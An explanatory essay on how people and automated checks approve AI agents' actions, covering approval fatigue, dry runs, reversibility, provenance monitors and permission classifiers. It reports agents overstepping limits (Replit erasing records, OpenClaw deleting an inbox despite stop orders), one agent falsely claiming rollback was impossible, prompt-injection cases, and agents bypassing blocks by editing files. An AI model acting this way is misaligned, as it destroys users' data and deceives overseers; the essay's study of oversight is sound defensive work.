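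Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suggested a simpler explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Someone who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times may press the button too early and realise it a moment later. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then found that people still missed rare targets in harder pictures that looked more like real baggage, even when they could correct their answers. A few seconds to withdraw an approval would be easy to add to an agent, but would only help people who had noticed the problem.

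Reading a request is more like sorting e-mail than searching a picture. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people were worse at spotting malicious messages when these were rarer. Approvers therefore seem likely to have the same weakness, though this finding doesn't establish how large it is for them.

Having machines check actions first can make bad actions either more or less common among the requests a person sees. If a system stops asking about harmless actions, bad ones make up a larger share of the remaining requests, which should help the approver. If it blocks bad actions before anyone sees them, their share falls, as in the invented example of 1,000 actions. Blocking can still be worthwhile. In that example, the machine blocked 40 of the 50 unwanted actions, so even if the approver stopped reading and approved everything else, only ten would get through,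 the same number as if a person had caught 40 without the machine's help.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Automation that works well can also make people less careful about monitoring it. Psychologists call this complacency, and it is closely related to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and explained them largely by how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks to do, because they then give less attention to the one a machine is already handling well. A developer who answers an agent's requests while working on something else is dividing attention in this way.

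*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which a computer's help made people worse at noticing events that were visible on their instruments. Volunteers monitored the instruments, which were always correct, in a simulated flight task. Some of them also had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When the computer failed to mention an event, the people who had its help responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who monitored the same instruments without it.

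Parasuraman and Manzey found these problems in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that practice doesn't remove complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. This makes sense if complacency comes from experience. People who check a reliable machine nearly always find that it was right, so they come to see checking as a waste of time, and telling them to stay alert doesn't change that experience.

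Letting people see the machine fail may work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) showed some participants in a simulated process-control task rare failures during training, and those participants later checked the machine's advice more thoroughly. But the training didn't remove the problem, and the experiment had only 24 participants. To train people this way, an organisation would have to produce believable failures and take people away from their work to experience them.

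Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this research to AI agents and warn that people who hand work over to a machine may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the result, because they get less practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to recognise signs of fatigue, and help them keep their skills. They also recommend that developers slow people down at important points. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't test these measures. They also point out that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval request nearly always works this way, because the agent has already chosen an action when the request appears.

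### Forcing people to engage

Some designs don't rely on people choosing to pay attention. The most drastic make the action nearly impossible. In a randomised trial at two medical centres in Philadelphia, one group of clinicians saw an alert that all but prevented them from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. They dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it at once. Such false alarms were rare, but doctors had no quick way round them.

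A milder version makes people deal with the important part of a message before they can go on. In *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013), participants answered the same dialog over and over before critical information appeared in a field that had been useless until then. For some participants, the dialog drew attention to the field by temporarily holding back the risky option. They were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who had an ordinary dialog. This is especially relevant to agents because the one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones will also appear in a place that people have learned to ignore. Holding back the option delays every request, including the harmless ones, so it makes sense only for actions that are rare or hard to undo.

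Number matching is the best-known design of this kind. Many companies have employees confirm each login by tapping "approve" on a phone. An attacker who has stolen a password can try to log in repeatedly until the employee approves, which is how an intruder got into Uber's systems in 2022. With number matching, the login screen displays a number that the employee has to type into the phone. An employee who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't let the attacker in by tapping absent-mindedly. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for login approvals in its Authenticator app in 2023. It adds a few seconds to each login, and an attacker can still get in by tricking the employee into typing the right number.

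Number matching works because the number comes from a screen that only the person logging in should be able to see. It doesn't make anyone think harder about whether to approve. If an AI agent's approval request displayed a number and asked the user to type it back, the user could do so without reading the command. Typing the name of the database that the agent is about to delete would be better, since the user would at least have to look at the name. But people can copy a name without thinking too, especially if they do it 20 times a day.

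### Why approvers may have a harder job

Doctors who override an alert have usually examined the patient, chosen the drug themselves and trained for years to judge such choices. The alert flags a possible problem with their decision, and they can weigh it against what they already know. When an AI agent requests approval, the agent has chosen the action and the person has to spot any problem, often without having thought about that particular action before.

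Approval requests don't always contain a warning. Drug alerts and browser warnings name a specific danger, but a request to run a command may look the same whether or not the command is harmful. Like an airport screener, the approver has to find the problem without being told there is one. High override rates in hospitals are therefore a poor guide to how often approvers will miss something, even though people may stop paying attention for similar reasons.

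Approvers may also lack the information they need to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so even an approver who reads every word has no reason to refuse. Fewer requests, a new layout or a compulsory pause wouldn't help, because the request doesn't show that the file contains the full invoice data.

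## Which checks should a machine make before and after a person decides?

In the invoice example, the approver can't see what "report.csv" contains, but software that recorded how the agent made the file can find out. Other checks are simpler, such as looking up whether a file exists. Their order matters, because some checks depend on the results of others and because a quick check can reject an action before the system spends time on a slow one. A sensible sequence would be to:

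1. save the exact action with all its parameters, so that every later step deals with the same action;
2. check that it is complete and well formed;
3. replace names and patterns with the actual files, accounts or people they refer to;
4. check permissions and standing rules;
5. do a dry run, or otherwise work out what would change;
6. establish whether anyone could undo the change;
7. trace where the data came from, if the action would send or publish any.

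UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, puts the early checks in the same order. Its example is an agent that proposes to publish students' grades. The program checks first that the proposal includes student IDs, then that the course exists, and then that the agent has authority to publish grades. It rejects a proposal that fails any of these checks, so only those that pass all three go to a person.

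### Finding the real target

A program often can't apply a rule until it has worked out what the names in an action refer to. In the branch example, the agent selected branches by a pattern, so the program has to turn the pattern into a list of 14 names before it can tell whether a rule against deleting release branches applies. If a rule lets an agent email only staff, the program has to check each address on a mailing list, since one of them may belong to an outside contractor. A file in the project folder may be a link to a file somewhere else, so a rule that permits edits inside the folder should go by the file's real location.

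If a name has several matches, such as two customers called Maria Lopez, the program should report them all instead of picking one. The agent can then look for the right one in material it already has, such as the e-mail that started the task, and the system needs to ask the user only if that fails.

Errors at these steps can usually go back to the agent with an explanation, so that it can correct the action without a person's help. This is riskier when a rule has forbidden the action, because the agent may try to do the same thing with a differently worded command, which the rule may not match. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Caper, that tells the agent to choose a safer alternative and not to retry a blocked operation in another form. But an agent can disregard an instruction, so it is safer to check what a command does as well as how it is worded.

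### Working out what would change

Software teams have long used previews and automated tests to prepare work for human review. Terraform, a widely used program for managing cloud servers, can list everything it would create, change or destroy before it does anything. The list marks values it can't predict, such as an address that the cloud provider will assign, as known only after the change. Many projects also run automated tests on new code before a colleague reviews it, so the reviewer doesn't have to check by hand whether the program still works. The cloud provider may still reject a change that looked fine in the preview, and tests detect only the kinds of failure that someone thought to test for.

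Previews are harder for agents that use shell commands, because a short command can start a long program. In an example from Wu, Chen and colleagues, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". A file in the project determines whether this deletes only files that the next build will recreate or deletes the source code and its history, so nobody could tell which would happen by reading the command.

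Caper therefore runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, then runs the command with network access switched off. It records which files the command changed, whether it read any passwords, and where it tried to connect. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy.

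Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool deletes or overwrites a file that it should have left alone. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without any approval step, the agent caused damage in 73 tasks. A model that saw only the conversation and the command reduced this to 18, but it also blocked 63 of the harmless twins. When the model first predicted the command's effects from the files involved, damage fell to 4 tasks, but the model still blocked 63 twins. When the model was given the observed effects instead, damage occurred in 8 tasks and the model blocked only one twin.

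Each task ran only once, so the difference between four and eight damaged tasks could easily be chance. The difference in false alarms is far too large to be chance, and it matters a great deal to approvers. If a system referred every blocked command to a person, the version that relied on predictions would ask about most harmless commands.

These tasks suit Caper, because the damage consists of file changes that are easy to see once the command has run. Its advantage was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks that also included leaked passwords and weakened security settings. Harm occurred in 6.7% of those tasks with Caper, compared with 14.8% for the best of six existing systems and 19.7% with no approval step.

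Some actions can't have a trial run. An e-mail or a payment takes effect as soon as it leaves the system, so Caper can only block the connection and record the attempt. A trial run may also miss a malicious program's harm if the program detects the test environment or acts later. Caper's model typically answers in about three seconds, but a person may take hours, and by then colleagues may have changed the files that the trial run used.

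### Whether anyone could undo it

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

- The action changes nothing.
- Someone can restore the earlier state exactly.
- A further action can bring about an acceptable equivalent at a known cost, as a refund might.
- Recovery needs another person's help or an unpredictable amount of work.
- The action is irreversible, which includes any deliberate disclosure of information to outsiders.

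Their software treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible. For exact restoration, they require a complete record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. They also require that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

In tests of several undo procedures, some destroyed other people's work. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else then added to a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both the agent's mistake and the later work, while merging the versions removed only the mistake. When both edits were on the same line, merging left the file as it was, so the later work survived but the mistake remained. In another test, the agent saved its changes in Git and a colleague then saved some more. The documented undo command removed the colleague's changes from the branch and left the agent's in place. An approval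 system therefore shouldn't treat an action as reversible just because an undo command exists. It also has to consider whether anyone else might change the same thing before the mistake is discovered.

Reversing a change on the user's own machine may not undo its effects elsewhere. For example, reverting a local file doesn't retract a release (*When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026). The design in *Parallax* (2026) saves the earlier state before any destructive action, but still calls for human approval of irreversible actions that affect outside systems, such as sending e-mail.

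People may also disagree about what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi published draft reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents use, and Sufi then reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system. Of the new ratings, 75 matched the old ones and 67 rated the tool as less reversible. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether outsiders would see the change. An organisation that uses such ratings should do its own check of the ratings for its most dangerous tools.

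The agent's own opinion is a poor substitute for a machine check. UT Austin's slides recount a case from July 2025 in which an agent from the company Replit erased live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then told the user that rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked.

### Where the data came from

Nobody can take back data once an outsider has read it, so the system needs to know what a file contains before the agent sends it. In the invoice example, the agent is allowed to read the invoices, create files and write to the auditor, but it breaks the user's instruction to send only totals by combining these actions. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

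To detect cumulative violations, they built a monitor that records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account of it. Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor links the file to everything that went into it. If L(x) is the recorded ancestry of an item x, and the agent makes a file z from inputs x₁, …, xₖ, then

L(z) ⊇ L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₖ).

The new file is linked to the origins of all its inputs, so the agent can't hide where data came from by copying it through several files. When the agent asks to send "report.csv", the monitor follows the links back to the raw invoice rows and compares what it finds with the user's restriction.

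Ancestry alone isn't enough, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor also has to consider how the agent made the file, such as whether it added up the rows or copied them. This is probably easier when the agent uses a tool with one defined function than when it writes the file itself, since a language model can put anything it has read into its text.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to violate the user's restrictions, and at 120 matching points where the action was legitimate. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It did better on local violations (38 of 40 detected) than on cumulative ones (69 of 80). Of the legitimate actions, it wrongly flagged five and returned "unknown" for two. Without the ancestry links, it detected only 48 of the 80 cumulative violations.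 Without the user's restrictions, it detected 30 and false alarms rose from five to 15, which suggests that generic warnings about sensitive data can't replace knowing what the user has ruled out.

They then let the monitor block actions. Attacks caused unauthorised effects in 6 of 120 runs with one agent, down from 52, and in 7 with another, down from 58. The agents also completed slightly fewer of their 120 legitimate tasks, with one completing 100 instead of 104 and the other 106 instead of 110. The monitor typically took 24 milliseconds per check, so speed is not an obstacle.

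The monitor did worse when its records were incomplete, detecting only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. It also blocked anything it couldn't assess, so the first agent completed only 92 of its 120 legitimate tasks. Real agents often use outside services whose workings no monitor can observe, so incomplete records will be common. The test was also fairly small, with 24 attack scenarios, repeated with variations, and two small language models.

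Half of the 240 test cases were violations, but violations are much rarer in ordinary work. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of which are violations, and the monitor has the same error rates as in the test. Leaving aside unknown results, it would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 41 false alarms. If it blocked all 50 actions, more than four-fifths of the blocks would be mistakes. If it referred them to a person instead, that person would consider 50 requests rather than 1,000, and about one in six would deserve refusal rather than one in 100. The monitor could therefore be too inaccurate to block actions on its own but still be very useful for choosing which ones a person should review.

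### Why "unknown" must not count as "safe"

After the checks, the system can return the action to the agent for repair, refuse it, carry it out without asking, or ask a person. It should return a malformed action and refuse one that a rule forbids. It can carry out an action without asking if the action is permitted, easy to undo and clearly part of the task. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, adds another option for medium-risk actions, which the system carries out while notifying an operator.

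A check may also fail to produce an answer. Suppose a program queries the server to find out who created the 14 branches and gets no reply. If the program can report only whether it found any that belong to colleagues, it will report that it found none. The approver may then think the branches are safe to delete and remove nine that colleagues still need. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by having their monitor first test whether its records are complete enough to judge the action. If they aren't, the result is "unknown", regardless of the other evidence.

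The system still has to handle unknown results. Blocking every such action is why the agent failed so many legitimate tasks when records were incomplete. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking a person instead, and stating which evidence is missing. This makes sense if the person can supply the answer. A user may well know that the colleague who owned a branch has left the company, but is unlikely to know whether a compiled program will contact an outside server. In that case, the system would do better to run the program in isolation or refuse the action. If the result is unknown only because a server didn't reply, it may be best to try again.

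The software that Yan built to apply users' standing rules also does not treat uncertainty as permission. It sits between the agent and its tools, and uses a language model to sort the tools into categories such as spending or deleting. The software asks the user if no rule exists, if the model fails to answer, or if the model's confidence is low. This can't help when the model is confident but wrong.

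Treating uncertain actions as dangerous also leads to more requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to recordings of 1,209 agent runs that involved no attack, and found that it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Their system would have held the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks, while the simple rule would have held it in 18. All the extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Automated checks reduce the number of requests only if the system acts on some of their results without asking.

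### Tying the approval to one action

UT Austin's slides describe a way to bind an approval to one exact action. The system computes a fingerprint of the complete action, a short code that changes if any detail of the action changes. The approval contains this fingerprint, the approver's identity, an expiry time set 15 minutes ahead, and a random number that the system will accept only once. Immediately before the action runs, the system computes the fingerprint again. The approval is void if the fingerprint has changed, the time has run out, or the system has already accepted the number.

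The number matters because some actions do more harm the second time. A user who approves paying an invoice hasn't agreed to pay it twice. The time limit matters because people change their minds and forget what they have approved.

The fingerprint covers only the action, so the system also has to record the facts the decision depended on and check them again. In UT Austin's example, an agent is about to publish a make-up quiz for one student, and the approval holds only if nobody has attempted or published the quiz in the meantime. In the branch case, the system could record the latest change on each of the 14 branches. If a colleague then adds work to one of them, the approval no longer covers deleting that branch. Some tools already work this way. Terraform does not carry out a saved plan if its record of the servers has changed since it made the plan, and a project can set GitHub to cancel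 approvals of a pull request when someone adds new code.

Deciding which facts to include takes some judgement. If any change voided an approval, users would have to keep answering the same request. If the system left out an important fact, it could carry out an action the user would no longer want.

European payment law already requires a form of binding. For remote electronic payments, the provider must link the customer's authentication to a specific amount and payee, according to the EU's banking regulator, the EBA. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the detailed regulation, requires the provider to make the payer aware of both. The provider must also generate a code specific to that amount and payee, which becomes invalid if either changes. A code for paying €50 to a bookshop therefore can't authorise a payment of €500 or a payment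 to anyone else. The EU is replacing its payment rules, but the new ones were not yet law in early November 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026).

The rule is weaker for batches of payments. According to the EBA, the code has to be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Swapping the amounts owed to two payees would change neither the total nor the list of payees. A batch can also contain thousands of account numbers, more than anyone is likely to read. An approval for a long list of deletions or e-mails has the same weakness if it covers only a summary.

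Binding also depends on the approver seeing the real action. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, after several people had signed the transaction that made the theft possible. The attackers had altered the signers' web page to show an ordinary transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of a wallet. The signers' separate signing devices displayed it only as technical data that was hard to interpret. The signatures matched the transaction that ran, even though the signers thought they were approving an ordinary transfer. To prevent this, a system has to produce the description and the fingerprint from the same saved action, and display the description where an attacker can't easily alter it.

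Ordinary software can have a similar gap even without an attacker. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) found that approvals in a current coding tool sometimes covered effects the user had not been shown.

The system should also check the result after the action runs. UT Austin recommends keeping a receipt of who approved the action and what effects the system observed, then comparing it with the actual state instead of relying on the agent's report. If the user approved deleting 14 branches and 15 are gone, checking right away lets someone restore the extra one while the server still has the data.

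### Holding the action outside the agent

None of this helps if the agent can act without waiting for approval. Yan begins with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when told to. Fortune (2026) identifies the researcher as Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, and the agent as OpenClaw. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue's messages ordering the agent to stop. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer running the agent.

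The instruction failed because it was only text in the agent's conversation. By Yue's account, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent lost it during compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue working. If separate software had held every deletion until Yue approved it, the messages would have stayed where they were even if the agent forgot to ask. The Replit case was similar. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but the agent had a password that let it make changes.

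Agents are also unreliable at correcting their own mistakes. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that gives the agent a summary of the changes each command has made and lets the agent reverse them. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks the agent reversed nothing, and 33 of those ended in damage. On the broader set of tasks, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than with no safeguard. One reason is that an agent can't take back a password once it has sent it.

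The hold should be as close as possible to the point where the action takes effect. According to *Guardrails and human review*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, when several agents work in a chain, the checks on incoming requests run only for the first agent, and the checks on final answers run only for the last. An agent in the middle could therefore delete something without triggering either, so OpenAI advises putting the check beside the tool that makes the change. AWS recommends enforcing its rules at a gateway that every action has to pass through, but the agent must not be able to bypass it. An agent that can run shell commands and has the password to a mailbox could contact the mail server directly, so it is safer to let only the gateway have the password.

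A system also needs a plan for requests that nobody answers. OpenAI recommends blocking sensitive security work if the review times out, and UT Austin warns against treating an absent approver as permission. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. For a deletion, the safe default is to do nothing. But if an agent asks to disconnect a server that is leaking customers' data, waiting lets the leak continue, so someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do if nobody replies.

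## Can a machine judge what the user intended?

In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent already leaves many judgements of intent to a second language model, called the classifier. If the classifier judges intent well, there is much less reason to reserve those judgements for people.

### How auto mode works

Most actions never reach the classifier. In the auto mode Anthropic described in March 2026, fixed rules let the agent read and search files. The agent may also edit files inside the project folder, since users can review those edits through version control. The user's own narrow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

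Auto mode is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An action isn't authorised just because it serves the user's goal, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster of computers and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is meant to block this because the user hadn't specified that job and it might have belonged to someone else.

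The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations, because an overreaching agent may offer a persuasive excuse, such as claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes tool outputs, such as the text of files and web pages, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. Without this information, the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from, such as whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" found that ID in a search or made it up.

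The classifier did worse on test cases of overreach when Anthropic also showed it the explanations and outputs. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's words therefore seem to help mainly by showing the classifier what to allow.

Anthropic has since added back some other facts. According to the product's documentation, *Permission modes* (as of November 2026), the classifier also reads the project's file of standing instructions. Before a command that could discard a project's unsaved changes, the software checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result. These additions give the classifier more information without making it rely on the agent's account.

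The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If the result is to block, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning step by step. Auto mode stops the action only if the second check also results in a block.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't end the task. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list, but the agent continues without waiting. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary approval requests again.

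### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overreach. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreach. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The second stage can only release actions the first would have blocked, so it can't reduce misses.

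With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a machine to notice.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 50 of which are overreach. At these rates, auto mode would block about 41 of the 50 along with 40 harmless actions, so about half of its blocks would be mistakes. Asking the user whenever the two stages disagree would produce about 810 requests, only five of them for overreach, and people are bad at finding anything that rare.

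In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

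The documentation now sets a strict rule for approving a blocked action. The user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. The machine can then rely partly on what the user wrote instead of inferring what they meant. It can do this more reliably, but users have to spell out things that a colleague would have understood.

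By August 2026, Anthropic had also strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a project was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the improvement may not carry over to a well-meaning agent that misreads a vague request. The August post gives no new miss rate for real cases of overreach.

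It does report that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But false alarms alone could explain the figure. At a rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### The comparison of real sessions

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, where serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 (a reversible change on the user's own machine) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity threshold that Anthropic tested.

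Users chose their own mode, which is one problem with comparing the percentages. Another is that they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the rate would be 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, which could give the safety systems more to flag. It also gives the agent more opportunities to do harm, so the bias could run in either direction.

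The grading could favour auto mode too. A model judged how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action, which is close to the judgement that the classifier most often gets wrong. If the grader, like the classifier, took "Clean up the PR" as a request for a force-push, it would count the damage as requested. Auto mode lets through the actions that look authorised to a model, so this error would hide more failures under auto mode than under manual approval. People, ideally the users themselves, could check this by regrading a sample of the sessions.

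### When the request is vague

The first independent test was much less favourable. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for routine work on software systems. Each request, such as "Clean up old branches", made the user's goal clear but left open which targets it covered, how much the action might affect or how risky it was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decisions with their own record of what each request allowed.

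Auto mode missed 81% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because more than a third of all the actions were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. In tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files, auto mode missed 92.9%.

Reviewing those edits wouldn't have solved the problem, because the classifier also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did review. Of every 100 out-of-scope actions, then, about 36 bypassed the classifier, 45 were reviewed and allowed, and 19 were blocked. The classifier blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions it reviewed and 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that the agent had overstepped.

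Ji and colleagues don't think their 81% contradicts the 17% that Anthropic reported, because the tasks were so different. They chose requests that leave unclear how far the agent may go, while Anthropic used cases that a person had already recognised as overreach. The 17% is a better guide to noticeable overreach in Anthropic's own work, and the 81% is a better guide to what happens when users are vague. Neither figure gives the rate for ordinary users, which depends on how often they are vague.

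Auto mode has changed since April, but later work found the same weakness. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (November 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code (Anthropic's agent), OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's checker did best, approving 13 of 24, but when the researchers repeated the decisions on the same actions, it approved 10 in one repeat and 16 in another. The user's intention was the same each time, so some of these decisions must have been close to guesses.

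The agents overstepped mostly when they had to work out the target from a ticket (a written record of requested work) or from a description of what the task covered. In the broadest group of requests, Claude Code and Qwen Code overstepped in 31% of cases and Codex in 75%. The checkers made better decisions when they had an explicit statement of what the user had authorised. Such a statement also helps the agent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a benchmark in which removing it from the request raised the rate at which Claude Code overstepped from 0% to 17.1%.

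### How Codex differs

In OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate model reviews requests to do something outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. In the seven refused cases, the agent found another way four times and asked the user three times, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

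OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice about what evidence to give its reviewer. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually sees tool outputs and the agent's messages to the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, so it could check who owns job "abc123". But it is more exposed to misleading text, and OpenAI's testers found ways to trick it into approving commands.

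Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. This can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83% on real cases, because artificial cases may be easier. On requests that employees had approved, Auto-review agreed 99.1% of the time. This shows that it rarely blocks requests that people would approve, but it doesn't show that it understands what they want, because people may have approved some requests without reading them. Trębacz and colleagues list fatigue among human reviewers as one of the reasons for building the system.

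In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, outside testers hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Claude's result is mostly due to the models' own resistance rather than to auto mode, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks off. Auto-review seems to have made a large difference for Codex, where the rate without it was 19.03%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these results.

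Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and working out what users intended. Error rates measured in 2026 may therefore soon be out of date, at least for intentions that a careful reader could work out.

### Are models better at this than tired people?

Anthropic justifies auto mode by arguing that a classifier checks actions more consistently than people do. Its experiment with 1,053 testers supports this, but the commands were so clearly dangerous that someone could have refused them without knowing anything about the task. The experiment therefore measured how well testers and the classifier recognised danger more than how well they judged the user's intent.

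A machine can recognize many unwanted actions without judging subtle differences in what users intend. For example, almost nobody who asks for a build wants it to delete the source code. In tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, a model that saw a command's observed effects, but not the user's request, allowed harm in only 1.0% of the dangerous tasks and blocked none of the harmless ones. When the model couldn't see the effects, giving it the whole conversation instead of just the command reduced harm but raised false alarms. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with their own check of effects, using the same model for both, harm on these tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. These tasks suit a system that runs the tool first, but the results show that some apparent failures to judge intent are failures to see what an action does.

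Understanding the request perfectly may not help a machine catch an attack either. Willison (2026) imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The user wanted to run the tests, so the download looks authorised, but the program that fetches the files steals data.

None of these studies compared people with a classifier on the same actions when the user's instructions were vague, which is when intent matters most. Even a tired user may still do better in these cases, because the user knows whether "old branches" included the ones on the server and the classifier has to guess. This advantage disappears if the user doesn't read the approval request, and a colleague reviewing the agent's work may never have had it. So there is good evidence that models recognise danger better than inattentive people, but not that they are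 better at judging what someone meant.

Even Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its documentation advises using auto mode when the user trusts the general direction of the task, but not as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations.

### Should the product change instead?

Mitchell and colleagues would object to comparing a classifier with people using today's approval requests. They argue that oversight fails partly because developers build products around the agent, and such systems present their work "on their own terms". The user has to check each step, follow the plan and foresee consequences while pursuing a goal of their own. If people do badly under these conditions, the product may be at fault, and handing the decision to another model would not fix it.

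They want developers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. For example, a product could ask people to write down what they expect before showing them the agent's proposal, or group related actions so that people can judge them together. They also recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgement, which is close to having machines do sanity checks while people judge intent.

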